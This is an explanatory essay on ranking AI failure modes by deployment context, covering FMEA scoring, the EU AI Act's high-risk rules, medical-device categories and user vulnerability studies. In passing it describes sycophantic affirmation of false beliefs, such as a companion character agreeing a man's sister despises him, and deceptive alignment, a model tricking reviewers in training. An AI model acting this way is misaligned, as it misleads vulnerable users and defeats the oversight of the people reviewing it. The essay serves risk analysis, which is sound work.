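# Ranking AI failure modes in context: how purpose, users, scale and mitigations change what comes first

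## Failure modes, harm and priority

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can go wrong in many ways. A chatbot may invent a court case, reveal someone's address, refuse a harmless request or agree with a user who is mistaken. The people who build and run these systems rarely have the time or money to fix every fault at once, so they have to rank them. Engineers faced the same problem earlier with weapons, cars and radiotherapy machines, and much of the vocabulary for ranking AI failures comes from their work. A failure mode is a particular way a system can go wrong, described separately from the harm it causes. A deployment is a system in use for a given purpose, by given users, with given safeguards. Which failure modes deserve attention first depends heavily on the deployment. For example, a chatbot that agrees with a user's false belief may waste a few minutes of a programmer's time, but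 it may lead a lonely person to break off contact with a sister.

### One failure, described in full

Suppose a user tells an assistant that antibiotics cure colds, and the assistant agrees. The claim is false because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. The failure mode is affirming a false belief.

The cause is whatever made the model agree with the user. Perhaps the people who rated the model's answers during training preferred answers that sided with them, and training strengthened the habit, which researchers call sycophancy. Perhaps the model learned the same mistake from its training text, or the user pasted in an outdated leaflet. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), the military's standard text on the subject, tells analysts to list every probable independent cause of a failure mode. That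 is good advice here because reducing sycophancy would not correct an error that came from the leaflet.

An effect is what follows from the failure. The Department of Defense text traces effects upwards, from the part that failed to the whole system. In the example, the first effect is a wrong sentence on a screen. The user then takes some leftover tablets, which may or may not cause an allergic reaction. Harm is damage to someone's health, property or other interests, and many effects involve none. The military definition of a failure mode includes its impact on the equipment's operation. For AI it is better to leave the impact out, because an analyst who writes "assistant causes allergic reaction" has assumed one outcome when others are possible.

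Severity is how bad the harm is if the failure happens and nothing stops it. The Department of Defense judges it by the worst potential consequence and sorts failures into four categories: catastrophic (death or loss of the weapon system), critical (severe injury or major damage), marginal (minor injury or damage) and minor (an unplanned repair). The worst-case rule suits a brake valve because an engineer can trace the possible consequences of its failure. It is little help with an assistant that will discuss anything, because almost any false belief could lead to a death through some chain of events, so every failure mode would be rated catastrophic. The analyst has to specify who the user is and what that user is likely to do before the rule can usefully rank the assistant's failures.

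Occurrence is how often the failure happens, always stated per something: per conversation, per user or per year. For the false-belief example, if we count at most one such belief per conversation, the rate is a product of two others:

P(assistant affirms a false belief) = P(user states one) × P(assistant agrees, given that the user states one)

A laboratory test that feeds false claims to a model measures how often the model fails when given one, but not how often users will make such claims. Ranjith (2026), in *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices*, suggests basing occurrence partly on validation data, so that a model with 94% accuracy has a failure rate of about 6%. This is a reasonable first estimate for a scanner whose daily inputs resemble the validation set, but an assistant's users may bring false beliefs far more or far less often than the test did. Incident reports usually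 can't supply the rate either, because, as Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, they rarely record how much the system was used.

Detection is the chance that a person or system catches the failure in time to prevent or limit the harm. A pharmacist who asks what the tablets are for can catch it in time, but a doctor who sees the reaction afterwards may only be able to treat it. On the classic scoring scale, a high detection score means poor detection, which often confuses people. Affirmed false beliefs are hard to detect because the user is often the only witness and already holds the belief. Ranjith expects AI failures in general to score between 6 and 10 on detection because they are so often silent, though this is a practitioner's judgement and the article gives no data to support it.

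### Three deployments

Consider three invented products, which could all run on the same underlying model.

Deployment A is a coding assistant that professional programmers at a software company use to write and repair code. Before any of the code reaches a customer, automated tests run it and a second programmer reads it. The false beliefs that come up are mostly about software. For example, a programmer wrongly believes that a function returns sorted results, the assistant agrees and writes code that depends on this, and a test fails.

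Deployment B is a free, general chatbot used by a very large public. People ask it about homework, recipes, taxes, symptoms and quarrels with relatives. The operator knows almost nothing about each user, and usually only the user checks the answer. The conversation about antibiotics takes place in this deployment.

Deployment C is a companion app for isolated people. Its character has a name, a manner and a memory of earlier conversations, and users talk to it most days, often late at night. One user is convinced that his sister has stopped phoning because she despises him. The character agrees with great sympathy, and he stops answering her messages. He also sees less and less of the people who might have told him otherwise.

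### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a procedure for going through a system function by function or part by part, asking how each can fail and what would follow. It came out of US military procurement. IEEE's overview, *Failure Mode Effect & Criticality Analysis (FMECA)*, dates the first formal version to 1949 and describes a 1980 text as its revision. The 1980 text excluded software. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, notes that some instead credit Ford with creating the method in 1977, when Ford and Toyota were already using it.

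Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) came to AI partly through hospitals. In 2016 a task group of medical physicists published a version for radiotherapy. Its scoring formula has become the dominant way to rank failures in that field, according to *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) applies that version to a workflow that uses an AI model to look for tumours in scans. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, lists the method among its responsible-AI practices in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*. Pan and colleagues extend it to AI agents that use tools and work in groups.

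Versions differ in detail. The core of the procedure, applied to the false-belief example, goes like this:

1. List the functions. One function of an assistant is to correct a user's mistaken premises.
2. List the ways each function can fail. The Department of Defense supplies a checklist for equipment that includes premature operation, intermittent operation and loss of output during operation. It translates rather well. The assistant may "correct" a premise that was true, correct some false premises and let others pass, or correct the user at first and give way when the user insists.
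3. Trace the causes of each failure mode and its effects, as far as any harm to a person.
4. Write down the existing controls, meaning whatever already prevents the failure, catches it or limits its effects. Deployment A has its tests and its second reader. Deployment C may have nothing to enter.
5. Score severity, occurrence and detection.
6. Rank the failure modes, choose actions, and repeat the analysis when the design changes. The Department of Defense requires every recommended action to end either in implementation or in a written reason for doing nothing.

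Steps 4 and 5 interact. Mercolli and colleagues first score as though no controls existed, to avoid biasing the team. They score again once controls are in place to measure the remaining risk, called the residual risk.

The usual way to combine the scores is the risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = S × O × D

Severity, occurrence and detection each get a score from 1 to 10, so the RPN runs from 1 to 1000. In the tumour example, Mercolli and colleagues consider a model that produces faulty output because it is not robust. They give this failure 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 10 for detection, so its RPN is 8 × 3 × 10 = 240. A hardware failure in the same system gets 5 × 1 × 1 = 5. The team should look at the model first, but it should not conclude that the model is 48 times as risky as the hardware, because the scores are expert opinions and multiplying them creates further problems.

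Some safety engineers think it is a mistake to apply FMEA to AI at all. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA belongs to hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure the rates. Software fails systematically, because of its design, and some of the worst failures emerge only from the whole system. This is a strong objection to relying on FMEA to find unknown failures. Pan and colleagues themselves describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure and presents it as current, so that a technician follows it, although no single component appears to have failed. CSIRO concedes that the method misses complex system-level failures. Deployment C raises a related difficulty, because the Department of Defense has analysts begin by treating each failure as the only one in the system, while a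 companion's influence can build up over many conversations that each look harmless.

The objection is weaker when a team uses FMEA only as a worksheet to write down who could get hurt, how often, and who would notice. Khlaaf's proposed alternative also scores hazards by probability and severity. Its main addition is that the analyst must first define the conditions of use.

### How large, whether acceptable, what first

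At best, a risk priority number (RPN) indicates how large a risk is. It doesn't show whether the risk is acceptable or what to work on first, though people often use it to judge all three.

Two radiotherapy papers use RPN cut-offs for different purposes. *Safety in MR-enhanced daily adaptive SBRT Radiotherapy* treats an RPN below 125 as low risk, one from 125 to 250 as medium and anything above that as high risk, which must be reduced. The department based these cut-offs on its own experience. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* examines failure modes that scored 100 or more, a threshold the team chose partly to keep the number of cases manageable. A failure mode with an RPN of 110 would therefore pass as low risk in the first paper but get a detailed review in the second. I see no contradiction, because the first paper's cut-offs reflect how much risk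 a department will tolerate, while the second's reflects how much work a team can do.

The two lines don't contradict each other, because one marks what a department will tolerate and the other marks how much work a team can do.

For the Department of Defense, the buyer decides what is acceptable. A contractor who cannot reduce a catastrophic or critical failure mode to a level the buyer accepts must propose alternative controls. Khlaaf adds that a tolerable level is hard to set for AI because nobody can quantify its novel failures the way engineers quantify failures in control equipment.

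Priority, the order in which failure modes get attention, depends on both the risk and what anyone can do about it. Suppose the operator of deployment B has found that the chatbot agrees with false medical beliefs and that a link to a crisis line is broken. The chatbot's agreement with false beliefs may well be the larger risk, but retraining will reduce it only slowly. The link takes an hour to fix, so the operator should fix it first. If a risk is unacceptable and has no remedy, the remaining decision is whether to run the product at all.

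*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to trick its human reviewers during training and later acts harmfully in pursuit of its own goals. The paper rates severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low but above zero and detection as extremely low, and concludes that the extreme score justifies significant investment in measuring and mitigating the risk. The conclusion may be right, but the argument leaves out a premise it needs, that the investment would achieve something. Investment in measurement is easier to justify than investment in mitigation, because the paper gives occurrence only as "low but non-zero", with no unit.

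### Why a failure mode alone has no priority

The worksheet for "affirms a user's false belief" can't be completed without naming a product. The causes column can be filled in, since sycophancy is a tendency of the model and a laboratory can test for it. But severity depends on what the belief is about and what the user will do next, occurrence depends on how often these users state false beliefs, and detection depends on who else is checking. In deployment A, the belief is about code and a test will probably expose it, though the analyst still has to ask which beliefs the tests don't cover, such as a mistaken idea about security. In deployment C, the detection entry looks much worse, even though the model and its sentence of agreement are the same.

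*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), a preprint, gives its tumour example a detection score of 10 for a case in which no experienced person reviews the images before the treatment decision. The remedy it discusses is to make sure physicians catch the model's errors, which would lower the score. If the score fell to 2, the RPN would drop from 240 to 48 without any change to the model.

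Older practice already assessed failures in context. The first step in the Department of Defense procedure is to define the system, including its missions, its environments and how long it will operate. Khlaaf asks for a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model, and draws a comparison with automated driving, where a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or a storm. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and evidence, and that the evidence is no longer valid once those conditions materially change.

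A developer that sells one model to many customers has to decide what to fix before all of them have described their products. It can list the uses it expects, rank failure modes for those uses, and revise both when customers use the model in other ways.

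## Stating what the system is for

A company that builds a model into a product can usually say what the product is for, and it should write this down before anyone scores a failure mode. "It summarises documents" is too vague. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) calls this a task and distinguishes it from a use, the specific problem someone wants to solve. A model that occasionally writes a false summary may be good enough for someone who wants the gist of a film review, but dangerous for someone about to sign a contract. IBM's *Incomplete usage definition risk for AI* (2025), an entry in the company's catalogue of AI risks, treats a vague description of use as a risk itself, because people then cannot work out which other risks apply.

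### Six questions for a purpose statement

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) ask providers to describe every context they have in mind and to keep the description consistent across manuals, advertising and technical documents.

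A statement needs a little more than this before a team can score it. The table lists six questions, with answers for the coding assistant (deployment A) and the companion app (deployment C). Suppose the company in deployment A makes invoicing software.

| Question | Deployment A | Deployment C |
|---|---|---|
| What is the intended use? | Programmers write and repair invoicing software | Isolated people chat with a character for company |
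| What other uses are foreseeable? | Questions about security, or scripts for live systems | Advice about relatives, illness or suicidal thoughts |
| What decision does the output feed? | Whether to add code to the product | Whether to answer a sister's message |
| Does the system advise or act? | It proposes code and a person runs it | It only talks |
| Who checks the output? | Automated tests and a second programmer | Only the user |
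| Can anyone undo the result? | Usually, but not after a data leak | Sometimes, but nobody can give back lost months |

### How the answers change severity

We can score the severity of the failure mode from the previous section, affirming a user's false belief, on a scale from 1 to 10. The scores here are only illustrations.

Judged by intended use alone, the companion looks like the safer product. If a programmer wrongly believes that a function sorts its results and the assistant agrees, someone loses a few hours, which might score 3. If the companion agrees with a user that a mediocre football team will win the league, the score is 1.

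Other foreseeable uses change this. The AI Act calls uses outside the intended purpose "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but "misuse" is a poor description of a lonely man telling a companion about his sister, since the product invites him to do it. If the character agrees that she despises him and he stops answering her, severity might be 6. Another user may believe that nobody would miss him if he died, and agreement could contribute to his death, so that belief scores 10. Deployment A has a similar problem on a smaller scale. A programmer who wrongly thinks a library encrypts passwords may expose thousands of customers, which scores 7. The team should therefore give beliefs about sorting and security separate rows in the worksheet.

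Who could get hurt depends on the decision the output feeds, and it may be someone who never uses the system. New York City launched a chatbot to help businesses understand the law. According to a speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), its wrong answers put employees and renters at risk of having their rights violated. The severity score for the same mistake can also depend on the decision. If the company made software for drug pumps instead of invoices, the sorting error could lead to a wrong dose, and its severity might rise from 3 to 9.

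Letting a system act rather than only advise mainly makes its failures harder to detect, because nobody reads the command before it runs. Severity is the harm a failure would do if nothing stopped it, so deleting a customer database is just as severe whether the assistant runs the command or a programmer copies it from the screen. Permission to act raises severity only when the software can do more damage than a person following its advice would, for example by repeating a mistake across every customer's account in a minute. The companion's failures would become more severe in this way if it could send messages in the user's name.

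Who checks the output should affect the detection score but not the severity score. If a team also lowered severity because a second programmer reviews the output, it would count the same safeguard twice. The statement should also record whether the checker can intervene. In the same National Academies workshop, the engineer Missy Cummings described people who could oversee autonomous vehicles but could not intervene to prevent a crash.

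A failure should score higher if its results can't be reversed. The company can replace faulty sorting code with the earlier version, so that failure stays at 3. It can't recall leaked passwords, so the security failure might go from 7 to 8. The man in deployment C can write to his sister next year, but she may not reply, so the score for that failure might go from 6 to 7. If the team adds a backup to make a failure reversible, it should count the backup with the other mitigations.

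### How the EU AI Act ranks by purpose

The AI Act applies this kind of reasoning to whole systems. A high-risk system is legal, but its provider has to meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. A system can be classified as high-risk in two ways.

The first covers AI that is a product requiring an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, toy or lift, or a safety component of one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so a feature meant only for convenience normally falls outside the definition. But *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that a system whose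 failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component anyway, so for these products at least, the effect of a failure can override the stated purpose.

The second route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas. In the European Commission's summary, they include:

- biometrics: identifying people remotely, sorting them into categories and recognising their emotions;
- critical infrastructure: road traffic, water, gas, heating, electricity and digital networks;
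- education: admissions, marking, placing students at a level and monitoring them for prohibited behaviour;
- employment: recruiting and managing workers;
- essential services: eligibility for public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, and emergency calls;
- law enforcement: judging the reliability of evidence or the risk of reoffending, among others;
- migration and border control: assessing asylum and visa applications, among others;
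- justice and democracy: assisting judges and influencing elections.

Neither deployment A nor deployment C is on the list as described, but a new feature could change that. If the software company used the assistant's logs to rate its programmers, the system would probably fall under employment. If the companion inferred sadness from the user's voice, it could count as emotion recognition, but inferring it from typed words would not, because the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data. The user would lose touch with his sister in either version, so the legal class is a poor guide to this product's worst failures.

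**The exemption and its limit.** Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task. Sorting university applications by the level applied for may qualify, but scoring the applicants does not.
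2. It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing a draft.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. One example is a tool that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading.
4. It performs a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions that an official will need.

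The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their health, reliability or performance at work. The Commission gives the example of a tool that checks hiring decisions for departures from past practice. The tool might meet the third condition, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

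Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify, but they must document the assessment and register the system. The Commission wants them to read the conditions narrowly. They can't avoid the class just by having a person approve each result or by splitting one system into several parts that look harmless. Checkers are treated the same way above, because a reviewer may catch a bad decision about someone's benefits, but the decision is still just as important.

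**Adding new uses.** The Commission can add a use to Annex III if its risk is at least equal to that of the uses already there. Article 7(2) sets out what it must consider:

- (a) The system's intended purpose.
- (b) How much people use it or are likely to. There is no fixed number of users, although some other laws set one.
- (c) The kind and amount of data it processes, especially sensitive personal data. A companion app would receive a lot of this without having to ask.
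- (d) How autonomously it acts, and whether a person can override it. Human control counts here, even though it does not remove a use that is already on the list.
- (e) Harm that it has already caused, or significant concerns about likely harm, as shown by reports to authorities or other evidence.
- (f) How intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect, and whether it would fall disproportionately on one group.
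- (g) How far people depend on the outcome, particularly if they can't reasonably opt out. A job applicant usually can't, whereas a companion's user can delete the app, at least in principle.
- (h) Any imbalance of power between the deployer and the people affected, and any vulnerability due to things like age, knowledge or social circumstances.
- (i) How easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. Damage to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible, which is stricter than the sixth question in the purpose statement.
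- (j) The size and likelihood of the benefits. A risk priority number has no place for these.
- (k) What existing EU law already does to prevent the risk or give people redress, leaving aside claims for damages.

This is a good checklist for anyone ranking deployments, but it doesn't weight its eleven criteria, so two careful teams could apply them all and reach different orders. The Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas, and ordinary companionship belongs to none of them. Adding a companion app like deployment C to the list would therefore probably take new legislation, however badly the app did on the criteria.

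Even for a listed use, the high-risk label applies to the system as a whole and does not rank its individual failures. A recruitment tool may print dates in the wrong format and also reject older candidates unfairly. The second failure is far worse, but the team has to make that judgment without help from the label.

The high-risk rules for Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated since the Omnibus, gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so further trouble with the standards will not automatically move them. In general, a system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules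 only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

The Act required the Commission to issue its classification guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft on 19 May. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. In mid-November, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidance as a draft. The final version won't be binding either, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

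### The medical-device matrix

Medical-device regulators have a finer scale. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national authorities, published a framework for software as a medical device, meaning software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device. The framework ranks software from Category I to Category IV, the highest, based on how serious the patient's condition is and what role the software's output plays in the patient's care.

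| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A condition is critical when accurate and timely treatment or diagnosis is vital to avoid death or long-term disability. A system's output "drives" management when it guides the next test or treatment, as in triage. It "informs" management when it adds to what the clinician knows without triggering near-term action.

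Software that judges whether an infection is bacterial is category IV when doctors in an intensive care unit use its answer to diagnose a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing and to decide whether to start antibiotics at once. The same software is category I when a doctor in a clinic reads its answer as background information about an otherwise healthy adult with a sore throat. If a doctor wrongly believes the infection is viral and the software agrees, the intensive care patient may die, while the clinic patient will probably have a sore throat for a few more days.

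The matrix helps set severity because it separates two things that a vague purpose statement merges. In intensive care, the category would drop from IV to III if the software only helped staff decide whom to test first. But the matrix grades the product, not its failure modes. A crash and a confident wrong answer in intensive care share a category, although staff will notice the crash and may not notice the wrong answer. The matrix also depends on the manufacturer's account of what the software is for. A companion app that some people use as a therapist falls outside it if its maker states no medical purpose.

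### When a model has no single purpose

All of this assumes that someone can say what the system is for. The operator of deployment B, the free general chatbot, might object that nobody can, because people ask it about recipes, tax returns and chest pain. Piorkowski and colleagues believe that use should decide which risks matter, but they concede that specifying how is hard because there are so many possible uses. The objection is serious, and there are at least three ways to answer it.

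One is to rank by observed use. The operator samples conversations, sorts them by subject and gives most attention to failures in the common uses. This replaces guesswork with evidence and stops a team from spending a year on a danger that never comes up. It doesn't help before launch, and it can miss rare uses with severe consequences. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is about stopping a prescribed medicine. In a random sample of 10,000 conversations, the chance of seeing no such conversation is

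(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

So more than a third of the time, the operator would find no sign of a use that could kill someone.

Another approach is to rank by the worst foreseeable use. The Commission's draft tends toward this. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable. The IMDRF framework similarly puts software meant for several medical situations in the highest category that applies. This approach is sensible for deciding a company's legal duties, because otherwise the company could avoid them by describing its product vaguely. It is much less useful for deciding what to fix first because, like the military's worst-case rule, it would put nearly every failure of a general chatbot at the top.

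The operator can also narrow the system's purpose by restricting how it is used. Deployment A is manageable partly because only the company's programmers have access to it. Excluding a use in the terms of service is much less effective. The Commission does not accept such an exclusion if the provider's examples or advertising promote the excluded use. A companion app labelled "for entertainment only" would fail that test if it were advertised as a friend who will help you through anything.

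The Act's new bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material show what a stronger restriction involves. A provider can break them without intending such output, if the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that a provider relying on contractual terms alone would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate. Restrictions that work also block some useful answers. A chatbot that refuses every question about medicines, for example, turns away people it would have answered correctly.

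For deployment B, it is probably best to rank each failure mode together with a specific use. "Affirms a false belief about antibiotics" and "affirms a false belief about a film star's age" then become separate rows with separate severity scores. Most rows come from observed use, which also indicates how common each one is. The operator adds severe foreseeable uses even if they haven't appeared in any sample, and removes a row only after tests show that a restriction works. The operator will need to revise the list as people find new uses. A customer that adapts the chatbot for a listed high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, needs its own purpose statement and may also take on the provider's legal duties under the AI Act.

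## Rating how vulnerable the users are

Even when a team splits a general chatbot's failures by use, each category covers very different people. If the chatbot agrees that antibiotics cure colds, most users who then take leftover penicillin tablets will get nothing worse than an upset stomach, but someone with a severe allergy could die. The team therefore has to ask who the users are as well as what they use the chatbot for.

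### Vulnerability depends on the failure

A user is vulnerable to a failure if something about them or their situation makes it more likely to harm them or makes the harm worse. If an AI says that penicillin cures colds, a doctor who is allergic to penicillin is unlikely to believe it, though the tablets could kill her. A healthy teenager may well believe it, but the tablets will probably do him little harm. Vulnerability also depends on the failure. Bad advice about savings could ruin a man with large debts, but bad advice about running shoes probably couldn't.

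Vulnerability also changes over time. Suppose a programmer using deployment A, the coding assistant, has just lost his wife. He is no more vulnerable to a mistake about a sorting function than he was last month, because the tests will still catch it. But if he opens a companion app that night, he is much more vulnerable to a character that agrees nobody needs him, though that may no longer be true a year later.

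A user's vulnerability can affect all three scores. In deployment C, the companion app, one man thinks his sister despises him. She is one of the few people he talks to, so losing her would do him more harm, which raises severity. He brings the subject up most nights, so the character has more chances to agree with him, which raises occurrence per user. Nobody else hears the conversation, so nobody corrects him, which makes detection worse. The team should enter each of these effects once. If it just labels him "isolated" and adds two points to every score, it won't be able to tell which effects it has already counted.

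### Scoring severity for each group

A team can add users to the worksheet in four steps:

1. Name the groups. For each failure mode, list the people it would harm more than most, and write down how. "Elderly people" is too vague for a false belief about medicines, whereas "people who take blood thinners" tells the team what to look for.
2. Estimate each group's share of the conversations in that row. Its share of the population can mislead, because people with eating disorders, for example, probably ask about skipping meals more often than others do.
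3. Score severity separately for each group.
4. Keep the score and share of the worst-affected group beside the average.

Suppose deployment B, the free general chatbot, sometimes agrees that skipping meals is a healthy way to lose weight. The numbers here are invented.

| Group | Share of these conversations | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with no relevant illness | 92% | 2 |
| People with diabetes who take insulin | 3% | 8 |
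| People with a current or past eating disorder | 5% | 9 |

Average severity = (0.92 × 2) + (0.03 × 8) + (0.05 × 9) = 2.53

An average severity of 2.5 makes this failure look like a nuisance. The worksheet should record both that average and the severity of 9 for people with an eating disorder, who have 5% of these conversations. The average is only a rough guide, since nobody has shown that a severity of 8 is four times as bad as a severity of 2. Which number should count for more depends on whether the operator ranks by total harm or harm per person.

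The fourth step could bring back the trouble with the military's worst-case rule, because a team that divides its users finely enough will find somebody for whom almost any failure is catastrophic. The first two steps partly guard against this. The team gives a group its own line only if it can explain how the failure would harm the group's members, and it keeps the group's share next to its score so that readers can see when a 9 applies to one conversation in a million.

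The second step raises a privacy problem, because the operator needs to know something about its users' health, money or relationships. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, similarly points out in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* that to detect suicidal thoughts, as California requires of companion chatbots, a company may have to monitor conversations and keep sensitive information about mental health. Ranking requires much less information. The team needs to know that about 5% of these conversations involve an eating disorder, but not which users had them. It can estimate this share from anonymous surveys, health statistics or software that reports only totals. Such software doesn't fully solve the privacy problem, because it still has to process private conversations.

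### The same advice for different people

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how much difference it makes to know who is asking. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions that were modelled on Reddit posts but included no personal details. The questions covered four themes in health and four in personal finance, from dieting and drinking to debt and buying a house.

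The researchers also used the internet to recruit people who had postgraduate degrees and said they had worked in healthcare or financial advice. For each theme, these participants wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several kinds of problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation.

Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on the likelihood and severity of harm and the quality of any warnings. It rated the same answers with and without a profile. The table gives the range of average scores across the three models.

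| Subject | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.6–5.0 | 5.4–5.8 | 4.4–4.9 | 2.9–3.2 |
| Health | 5.0–5.1 | 5.1–5.4 | 4.0–4.5 | 2.8–3.0 |

The score fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients and rose slightly for clients with low vulnerability, which suggests that the judge's generic user was fairly comfortable.

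One profile describes a 17-year-old girl who has recently regained a healthy weight after anorexia. The question is how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The model recommends eating less, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist every two weeks. This is ordinary advice for most people, but it could trigger a relapse in her. The answer suggests that anyone with a history of disordered eating should see a professional, but only after all the instructions.

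The paper's other example is less convincing. A delivery driver with $3,500 of credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance, and the model suggests putting it in a savings account while he decides. Kempermann and colleagues object that the account earns about 4% while the card charges more than 20%. If the inheritance would cover the debt, waiting a year would cost him at least

$3,500 × (0.20 − 0.04) = $560

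But the same answer also tells him to pay off expensive debts, so his loss depends on which part he acts on first.

Real users often mention their circumstances, and the model might then give safer advice. In a second study, the researchers added one, three or five facts from a profile to each question. They chose either the facts that professionals considered most relevant or the facts that regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. The results were similar because the two sets of facts were mostly the same.

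Adding five of the extra facts reduced the difference between the two ratings for highly vulnerable clients from about 1.8 points to about 0.8 on finance, and from a little over 2 points to about 1.4 on health. The users' survey answers about what they would mention may be unreliable, since people don't always do what they say they would.

There are two reasons to distrust the exact numbers. First, Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally validate the judge against human experts. They find the similar pattern across all three models somewhat reassuring, but one judge rated all three and could have made the same mistake each time. Second, they told the judge that, when it rated with a profile, highly vulnerable users "may score 1 point lower" than the scoring rules would otherwise suggest. That instruction could account for up to half of the two-point drop in the first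 study and most of the gap that remained in the second.

The direction of the result is still plausible, and the anorexia example is persuasive even without a score. A team should write a few user profiles for its own deployment, test the system's answers against them, and have a clinician or financial adviser check a sample of the ratings. It should not subtract two points from every safety rating for vulnerable users.

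### Vulnerability in real conversations

Invented clients can't show how often vulnerable people use a system. The best evidence on that comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, at the time of the study. The team had a Claude model classify the conversations and summarise them in groups, so the researchers did not read individual users' messages.

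About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or an imminent threat to someone's safety. The researchers found severe "reality distortion potential" in about 1 conversation in 1,300 (0.076%), meaning that the assistant did something that could leave the user with badly mistaken beliefs, such as confirming a delusion about a government plot. The assistant most often did this by agreeing sycophantically, and the most common subject was what other people think or feel. The man in deployment C fits this pattern closely.

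The researchers also looked for conversations in which users let the assistant make their moral judgments or personal decisions. Moderate or severe cases of any of the three problems occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. An overall rate would therefore greatly understate the problem for a companion app and overstate it for a coding assistant.

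The more vulnerable a user seemed, the more often the conversation had the potential to mislead them or take over their decisions. Among those conversations, signs that this had actually happened were also more common when the user seemed more vulnerable.

The study mostly measures the potential for harm, though, not harm itself. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief. In some of these cases, users had ended relationships or lost money. The true rate is probably higher, because someone who acts on bad advice may never come back to say so.

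The study is also observational, so it can't show that vulnerability caused the extra risk. People in a crisis may simply ask about riskier subjects. The same model rated both vulnerability and distortion from the same transcript, so one rating may have influenced the other. In the researchers' checks, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. Some of the "severe" cases may therefore be moderate ones, which matters a good deal because severe cases are so rare.

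A team that uses the 1-in-300 figure for its second step should keep in mind that it is a share of conversations, and one person in trouble may have dozens of them. OpenAI, by contrast, has published prevalence figures based on users. The 1-in-300 figure also leaves out anyone who didn't mention their troubles. A companion app for isolated people probably has a much larger share of vulnerable users than Claude does, so its operator needs its own estimate.

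User ratings won't reveal the problem either. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with the potential for distortion got above-average approval. An AI companion could therefore get very high ratings from the people it harms most.

### Minors and companion chatbots

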